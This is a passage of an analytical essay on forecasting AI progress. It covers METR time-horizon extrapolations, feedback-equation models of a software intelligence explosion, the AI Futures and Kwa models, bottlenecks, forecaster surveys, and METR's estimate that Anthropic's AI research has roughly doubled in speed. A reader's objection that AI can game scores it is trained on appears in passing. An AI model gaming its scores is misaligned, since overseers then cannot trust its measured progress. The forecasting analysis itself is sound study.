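| 167 hours (one work-month) | February 2028 | September 2029 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | March 2029 | October 2031 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| 6,000 hours (three work-years) | August 2029 | September 2032 | October 2029 | June 2032 |

The current horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves it by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. Statistical choices can cause bigger errors. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty changes the 80% horizon about tenfold, which moves the date by a year or two. But most of the spread in the table comes from the doubling time and the required horizon. Nobody has measured the required horizon, so forecasters must judge whether an AI needs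 to handle a month or three years of work before it can replace a company's programmers.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. The November trend reaches that horizon in mid-2027, about two doublings from now. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 study of the software business, extends similar trend lines to one work-year, but its uncertainty bands include only the variation among models, not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

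### Exponential or faster

Some forecasts, including *AI 2027*, use a curve that bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. One argument for this curve is that later doublings may require less new ability than the early ones did, since a person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one. Another is that better agents speed up the research that produces their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

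The difference is large because a curve of this kind can reach infinity on a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes $D$ months and each one after it takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take

$$D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{1-r}.$$

With $D = 3.6$ months and an illustrative value of $r = 0.9$, the sum is 36 months. Counting from November 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029, which in this model means an AI can do tasks of any length at the stated success rate. Under plain exponential growth, the horizon keeps growing but stays finite.

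The record so far fits either a steadily shortening doubling time or a single speedup. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks like a steady shortening. By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the version 1.1 results, attributes the faster pace since 2024 to a single change, the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they can't multiply it by ten again once it uses a large share. The post therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

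If the 3.6-month doubling time is right, growth had not slowed by November 2026. The doubling time had not clearly kept shrinking either. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) recorded an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Mythos reached 3.1 hours nine months later, on a slightly different suite, which is nearly three doublings at about three months each. A commenter there noted that the upward-bending curve for *AI 2027* had reached four hours by the end of 2025. That curve rose faster than the measured horizons, though the data are too noisy to rule out a gentler upward bend.

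A forecaster who expects the horizon to grow exponentially still has to decide what finite horizon would amount to full automation, and there may not be one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models task lengths with a Pareto distribution. Above some length, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than $H$ is proportional to $H^{-k}$, so each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining hours and never eliminates them all. If $k$ were 0.5, a 36-fold increase in the horizon, from one work-month to three work-years, would leave a sixth of the previously out-of-reach hours.

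This may be too pessimistic, because people break long projects into shorter ones. An AI with a one-month horizon could get through much of a three-year project if a manager divided up the work, but someone would still have to do the dividing and notice when the plan stopped making sense. A failure rate of one in five is also too high for a lot of work. And METR measures the horizon on software tasks, so even an infinite horizon wouldn't by itself amount to AGI.

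### Work that a program can't score

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than most jobs. They rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But performance on both groups improved at similar rates. This suggests that messiness reduces the length of tasks agents can finish by a constant factor, without changing how quickly that length doubles. Kwa and colleagues couldn't rule out a slower trend on the full range of software engineers' work.

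Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on video understanding, which found little correlation between human time and AI success. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even a careful estimate of the time horizon doesn't mean much for such work.

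METR tested models' judgement directly in its November update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then marked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test and wasn't surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning needs a quick, clear signal of success, and there isn't one for a good research question.

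These are only a couple of tasks, judged by small groups of people, but they are relevant to the milestones that forecasters care about most, because a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs excellent research taste. An agent could complete week-long coding tasks and still be far from having it.

Records of what employees delegate are closer to real work than any benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company's agents finished without help 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

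In an earlier, more upbeat post in September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fortune (2026) describes these as hours that the *agents* spent, so they aren't comparable with METR's human hours. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that the September success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the success rates look better or worse than they were.

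### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that, for the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He puts the best model's horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

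One objection Naam addresses is that he converts his benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of using METR measurements. At about 5 points per doubling, a score that is 10 points too high makes the horizon four times too long. METR's November result suggests that this matters. A work week at 50% success means about 8 hours at 80%, far short of 26.7 hours, and it cuts the ratio from 133 to about 40. His like-for-like ratio of 33 fits METR's result better, since it implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours. It is also less open to the objection that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data he used.

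Another objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. METR's team checked that a person could complete every task in the original suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that has no fix. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Given the slope of METR's curves, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

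The human hours may differ too. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched their benchmark horizons only when the contractors' times were used as the task length. The experts METR times are also outsiders, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so an hour of their work might equal five or more by METR's measure. Multiplying five by the fivefold effect of impossible tasks gives 25, most of the way to Naam's 33. The 15% is invented and nobody outside OpenAI can check the rest, but effects of a believable size could account for the gap. This offers employers little reassurance, since their own staff are insiders too and some of their tasks are also impossible.

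The claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess, because researchers delegate harder and vaguer work as agents improve, so the success rate understates progress. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this. In the example above, a rise in impossible tasks from 15% to 17% would cancel most of a doubling at 80% success but almost none of one at 50%. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is nearer the middle of the curve. On METR's slope, it amounts to about 1.75 doublings in seven or eight months, or one every four to five months, which is somewhat slower than the benchmark's one every 3.6 months.

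Naam's 12-minute horizon in October 2026 is 9.7 doublings short of a work-month. Agents would reach a work-month in September 2029 if internal horizons double every 3.6 months, or in mid-2032 if they double every seven. A fixed gap of the size he describes would therefore delay the early-2028 date by one and a half to four and a half years. A widening gap would delay it further, but his evidence for widening is four months of data from one company.

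## Models of takeoff: how fast AI could speed up AI research

Extrapolations of the time horizon assume that its past growth rate will hold or change in some simple way. Takeoff models are meant to explain what produces that growth rate. They represent a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does more of the work or does it faster.

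Suppose a company's agents find a method that halves the computation needed to train and run a model. The same chips can now run twice as many copies of the agents, all of which can look for the next improvement. This loop doesn't require new chip factories, so Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) treats it as faster and harder to govern than one that requires new hardware. A runaway version is called a software intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity, and happens only if the supply of automated research grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

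### The feedback equation

Most of these models borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. If $S$ is software efficiency (how much a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing) and $R$ is research effort, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures diminishing returns, or how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

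The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the number of doublings in software efficiency that a company gets from each doubling of research effort. If a company doubles its effort for good, progress speeds up and then slows again as the easy ideas run out. By the time it has returned to its old pace, efficiency has doubled $r$ times. (This $r$ is unrelated to the shrinking fraction in the time horizon example.)

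Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

$$b = 2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\beta(1-r)}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer.

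With $\beta$ set to 1 and $r = 1.5$, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to about 20 months. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

| $r$ (with $\beta = 1$, first doubling 6 months) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to infinite efficiency |
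|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 35 months | 46 months |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 12 months | 12 months |

No real system becomes infinitely efficient, so the last column only gives the date by which the equation must have stopped applying. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that in finite natural systems some friction usually bends this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve long before the singularity. Nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

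$r$ determines whether the loop runs away, but the speed also depends on $\beta$. If $r = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$, then $\lambda = 1.5$, and doubling the number of researchers would nearly triple the pace of research. That is hard to believe if only the headcount grows, but easier if the researchers also get smarter. If $\lambda = 1$ instead, with the same $r$, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the runaway takes 29 months. The AI Futures Project sets $\lambda = 1$, so its figures for $b$ don't match the table.

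### Estimates of r

If effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Neither rate is well known, so $r$ is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite some estimates that algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year and others of about 6 times. If research effort tripled each year (an invented figure), $r$ would be 1 by the first estimate and 1.6 by the second. If effort only doubled, $r$ would be 1.6 by the first and 2.6 by the second.

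It's also unclear what should count as effort. AI companies hired more researchers over the period, but they also gave each one far more computing power for experiments. Some of the progress naively attributed to researchers came from that extra computing power, and in a software explosion the stock of chips is fixed.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* covers estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three put a lot of probability on $r$ being above 1, but they rest on weak data and on models that probably have the wrong form. The post calls the evidence for a software intelligence explosion suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments as the best way to make progress. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) read the evidence more favourably, as suggesting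 that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

*AI 2027* originally used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points in its takeoff model. The same formula gives about 0.79 for the median settings of its forecasters' December 2025 model. Their best guess thus crossed the threshold from a runaway to a fizzle within eight months, mostly because they found a new way to estimate how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions.

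One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. That worry seems fair for every model in this section. The equation lets us work out what follows from a given $r$, but not what $r$ is. AI companies hold much of the data that could be used to estimate it, and Forethought argues for making that data public.

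### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages but uses the same formulas in all of them. In the first, AI automates coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need, originally from the trend in time horizons. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate this amount, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The model then simulates when effective compute will reach that amount, given an AI company's chips, its staff and the help AI already provides.

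In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%. The real share can't exceed 100%, but a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would not reach it at any finite level of capability, so some coding tasks would always be left to humans. Any ceiling above 100% would avoid this, and the choice affects how long the last few tasks take to automate.

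Early help from AI matters less in the feedback equation than in the model behind *AI 2027*, which implicitly ignored diminishing returns. In that model, a twofold speed-up in research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. The feedback equation makes the doubling temporary because new ideas get harder to find. Accounting for diminishing returns and lowering the estimated speed-ups before full coding automation moved the predicted coding milestone about two years later.

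The second stage runs from AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Once code costs almost nothing, the company can set up experiments much faster than its chips can run them, so further gains have to come from research taste. Since August 2026, Lifland's median assumption has been that the best researcher at a company gets four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The length of the stage depends mainly on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves after that.

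In the model, adding more automated coders brings limited gains, because 100 times as much coding labour working in parallel is worth about as much as making the coders 10 times faster. When Kokotajlo checked his settings at the point where coding labour was worth this tenfold speed-up, AI had the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. He thought that sounded about right, and many of the settings rest on judgements of this kind.

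The third stage begins when AI no longer needs human researchers. The main question is whether better research taste alone, without more chips or better coding, can make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before. But doubling times shrink in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the old *AI 2027* model.

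Takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps buying chips. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. His own odds are higher, especially for three years, largely because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them or speeds up the rest of the economy.

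The August 2026 version also simulates the training of the company's leading model. Earlier versions applied every new algorithm immediately, even though a better training method makes agents smarter only after someone uses it to train a new model. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

A toy version of the feedback equation shows why. In it, $r$ is again 1.5, but the automated researchers improve only every three months, when the company trains a new generation. After 21 months, when efficiency in the original equation has already become infinite, the software is about 17 times as efficient as at the start. After 30 months it is about 400 times as efficient and still accelerating. Waiting for retraining removes the singularity and delays the explosion by about a year, but doesn't prevent it.

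To allow for other possible delays of this kind that nobody has thought of, Halstead sets a minimum of six months between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of his simulations. He also sets a maximum in some simulations, which can be as short as two years, because the model leaves out hardware research that could shorten the gap.

### Davidson's model and METR's

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, often called the compute-centric model, is a predecessor of the AI Futures Model. It bases its threshold for AGI on an estimate of the computing power needed to train something like a human brain. It also divides hardware and software research into many tasks. The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of these tasks than to do the first 20%. If this gap is narrow, AI goes from doing 20% of the research to doing all of it within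 a few generations of models.

At each step, the model calculates research effort from the share of tasks automated and the chips available, then uses an equation like the one above to find the gain in effective compute. That gain allows more tasks to be automated. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating it for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same brain-based estimate of the compute AGI requires, adds feedback from the wider economy, and predicts 2034. This estimate is the weakest part of both models, since nobody knows whether a brain's computing power is a good guide to how much an AI needs.

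Thomas Kwa, who also led the original time horizon study, thought that the newer model had become too complicated. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and just one of them, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move AC from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. Its two equations are

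$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\!\left(v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is the company's computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The function $\sigma$ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 towards 1, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation spreads from there. Humans do only what AI can't, so they have $L/(1-f)$ workers' worth of time for each remaining task. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and to computing power.

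Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and half of AI research tasks, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He ran simulations with the uncertain parameters drawn at random from ranges. In the median simulation, automation reaches 99% in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

Those enormous numbers don't come from a software explosion. When $f$ is near 1, effective labour grows in proportion to $S^{v}$, so with fixed staff and chips the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $S^{\alpha v-\beta}$. In Kwa's ranges, $\alpha v$ is at most about 0.23 and $\beta$ is at least 0.3, so the exponent is always negative and progress would slow down if the company stopped adding chips and people. Most of the extra output comes from computing power, which he assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly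 after that.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His model does show that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require a singularity, superhuman research taste or even complete automation. But he took his ranges from other forecasting models and from asking colleagues, so his rough agreement with the AI Futures Project is weaker support than agreement between two independent estimates would be. He spent about 15 hours on the project and puts little weight on the exact year. Nobody can test the model properly on the past, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

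### Bottlenecks

People who doubt a fast takeoff usually accept that the loop exists. They think that something in it will refuse to speed up. The simplest version concerns tasks that AI can't do. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If 10% of the work can't be sped up, making the other 90% ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3, and making it infinitely fast gives a factor of 10. Fitting ten years of progress into six months is a twentyfold speed-up, so AI would have to handle at least 95% of the work. The rest might include investigating a strange result that no test was designed to catch, or deciding which of a thousand promising projects should get the company's largest training run.

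One reply is that researchers can rearrange their work to need less of whatever is scarce. Kwa rules this out to be cautious, while the AI Futures Model includes a little of it for coding, with a substitution parameter $\rho$ of $-2$ (minus infinity would mean no substitution). In the standard formula, the limit on the speed-up then becomes $(1-f)^{1/\rho-1}$. With the same 10%, even this weak substitution raises the limit from 10 to about 32.

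Another reply is that the remaining 10% of the work will shrink. A task that one generation of models can't do may be possible for the next, and AI researchers are well placed to work on the obstacles in their own field. I think most readers will find this the stronger reply only if the remaining tasks are difficult in ways that better models can overcome. If the tasks depend on months of waiting or on trust between people, smarter models won't eliminate them quickly. Even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, so takeoff could be fast despite the limit.

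Computing power for experiments is a more serious limit, because it applies even if AI does every task. Automated researchers may have many more ideas, but they must share the same chips to test them. Kwa's ranges put $\alpha$, the exponent on labour, between about 0.1 and 0.35. At those values, with a fixed stock of chips, 99% automation multiplies labour by 100 but makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster.

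Better algorithms partly ease the shortage of computing power, because they also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Better research taste helps too, because a researcher who picks the right experiments can run fewer of them. A company with nearly free labour could also move towards research that needs more thought and less computing, as Lifland expects.

Small experiments can be misleading. James Tillman of Forethought points to algorithms that help only at large scale, such as the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text). Automated researchers limited to small tests could reject an algorithm as important as the transformer because its results looked mediocre.

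Adding researchers can't shorten serial delays. Training a model from scratch takes months, which Eth and Davidson treat as one of the two main bottlenecks, along with expensive experiments. They find possible workarounds for both. For example, a company could update an existing model instead of starting again, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Either choice sacrifices some capability, so doubling times would probably shrink less than the simple equation implies.

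In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. He argues that AI improves quickly at anything with a clear score, as it did in mathematics, and that much of AI research has a clear score.

In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers readers who disagreed. One of them, Cindy Wu, objects that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that it can't game, which she considers most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods invented for one narrow test have also turned out to work widely, as the transformer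 did after it was developed for translation.

He answers the objection that progress depends on data with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without needing expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

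This is a good answer for early training, where the goal is to predict text, but it is less convincing for the long, vague tasks that today's agents struggle with. Models failed METR's task of designing useful evaluations, which is the skill Wu has in mind. Patel himself says current models are worse than people at almost everything. His forecast requires AI to become excellent at research while it is still mediocre at other things, and then to fix those weaknesses.

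### The odds of a fast takeoff

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. In a small pilot study in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029.

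The definition requires effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Genewein and colleagues consider tenfold annual growth a conservative estimate for the past decade. If effective compute grew at that rate over those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years to meet the definition. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that a rapid acceleration would most likely come from improving models after their initial training.

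If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their forecast to 18%, while the experts would barely change theirs, to 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks would have made little difference to either group, since many of them expected it by 2027 anyway. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical, and the bottleneck arguments are the obvious reason for such doubt.

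With just 8 experts, changing one or two answers could shift a median a lot, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only 5 of them had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. The experts gave their forecasts more than a year before METR reported, in November 2026, that progress at Anthropic had already sped up.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a similar disagreement on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. By Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. They agreed that this isn't a huge difference, and that even a chance of about 20% warrants a serious plan.

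Erdil said they differ mainly in how much they believe in the software-only singularity. He describes this as the claim that better AI can keep using a fixed pool of chips and real-world data more efficiently, through many orders of magnitude, until ten years of progress fit into about six months. He thinks the evidence justifies perhaps a 10–20% chance of this happening in the next three years. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

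Kokotajlo thinks that, if nobody substantially slows the AI companies down, AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something new, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil could accept much of this timetable and still give a far lower probability of an explosion. For example, if both gave full automation of AI research before 2029 an 80% chance (an invented figure), then to reach their overall estimates Kokotajlo would need to put the chance of an explosion soon afterwards at about 65%, and Erdil at 25%.

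## Measured speed-ups of AI research and the forecasts they changed

Every takeoff model needs a figure for how much AI already speeds up research. Kwa had to assume one, and the AI Futures Project based its figure on surveys and colleagues' opinions. In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The estimate was so much higher than the AI Futures Project expected that the group rewrote its forecasts within a week.

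### Three speed-ups

AI can speed up coding, all of a researcher's work, or the overall pace at which models improve. People state all three as multiples, so they are easy to confuse, but 1.7x faster progress is a far bigger change than 1.7x faster coding.

Cotra explains why. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods, and AI assistance mostly speeds up the second. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need chips as well as labour. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, methods improve with the square root of labour, so

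$$\text{pace} = (1-s) + s\sqrt{L},$$

where $L$ is the uplift of research labour and $s$ is the share of past progress that came from better methods. Cotra's figures imply that $s$ is between a half and two-thirds. The table also assumes, for illustration, that researchers used to spend half their time coding.

| Where the 1.7x speed-up is | Research labour | Discovery of better methods | Overall pace |
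|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 1.26x | 1.12x | 1.06–1.08x |
| All research labour | 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.15–1.2x |
| Overall pace of progress | 4.2–5.8x | 2.05–2.4x | 1.7x |

Under these assumptions, faster coding alone could not produce the bottom row. Even infinitely fast coding would only double research labour and raise the pace by less than 30%. If the pace is 1.7x, AI must also be helping with the rest of the work, or researchers must have reorganised their work around code that takes little effort to write.

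The bottom row is also too low once the faster pace has lasted a while, because ideas get harder to find and AI has to help more and more to sustain that pace. For a doubled pace, Cotra starts with a labour uplift of 4x to 9x and ends up at perhaps 10x. A 10x uplift is equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because the extra researchers would get in each other's way.

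### Timing programmers

Coding is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can time the same people with and without AI. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, using 246 tasks from open-source projects the developers knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

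The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown result is out of date. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and their measured speed still matters, because most later estimates of uplift come from asking people.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises a larger follow-up, which found speed-ups of about 1.2x among developers from the first trial and 1.04x among new recruits. Neither estimate was clearly different from no effect. METR thinks both are too low because developers who found AI very useful were less willing to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it, and some who did join held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. Random assignment can't correct for this, since it only applies to the people and tasks in the experiment.

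Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x. In an April 2026 survey about Mythos, the geometric mean was 4x, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12x from internal models this autumn.

In a discussion started by the LessWrong user wunan, one sceptic rejected the Opus figures because METR's trial had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state precisely what it is measuring, and suggests that an outside party should question the staff.

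The true uplift could be well below 12x and still be very large. The 2025 trial alone would not be enough to support a correction from 12x to 1.2x, because the developers in that trial were wrong by a factor of about one and a half.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which doesn't depend on how productive anyone feels. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis but did not pay it.

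The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the chart, in which growth rises from about 15 points a year to about 29, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Under other assumptions, including different estimates of how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

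Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speed-up were 1.3x or 3x.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and think other causes played a larger part when it began in late 2025. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7x as fast as before. The 80% is a judgement by people who have seen the data, and outsiders can't check it.

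They can't check it because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The missing material includes METR's reasons for ruling out training compute and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to say that the report had been redacted and to publish its main conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the unredacted report wouldn't have settled the matter either.

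The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but find it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing the week of METR's report, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones.

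### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has let METR publish, but most of it measures activity. OpenAI reported in its September post that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth over $7,000. The median comes to over $150,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

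OpenAI's researchers were also contributing code faster, and in August each active experimenter ran more experiments than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Some of the help from AI is clearly real. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw fewer people come, and one team stopped holding them.

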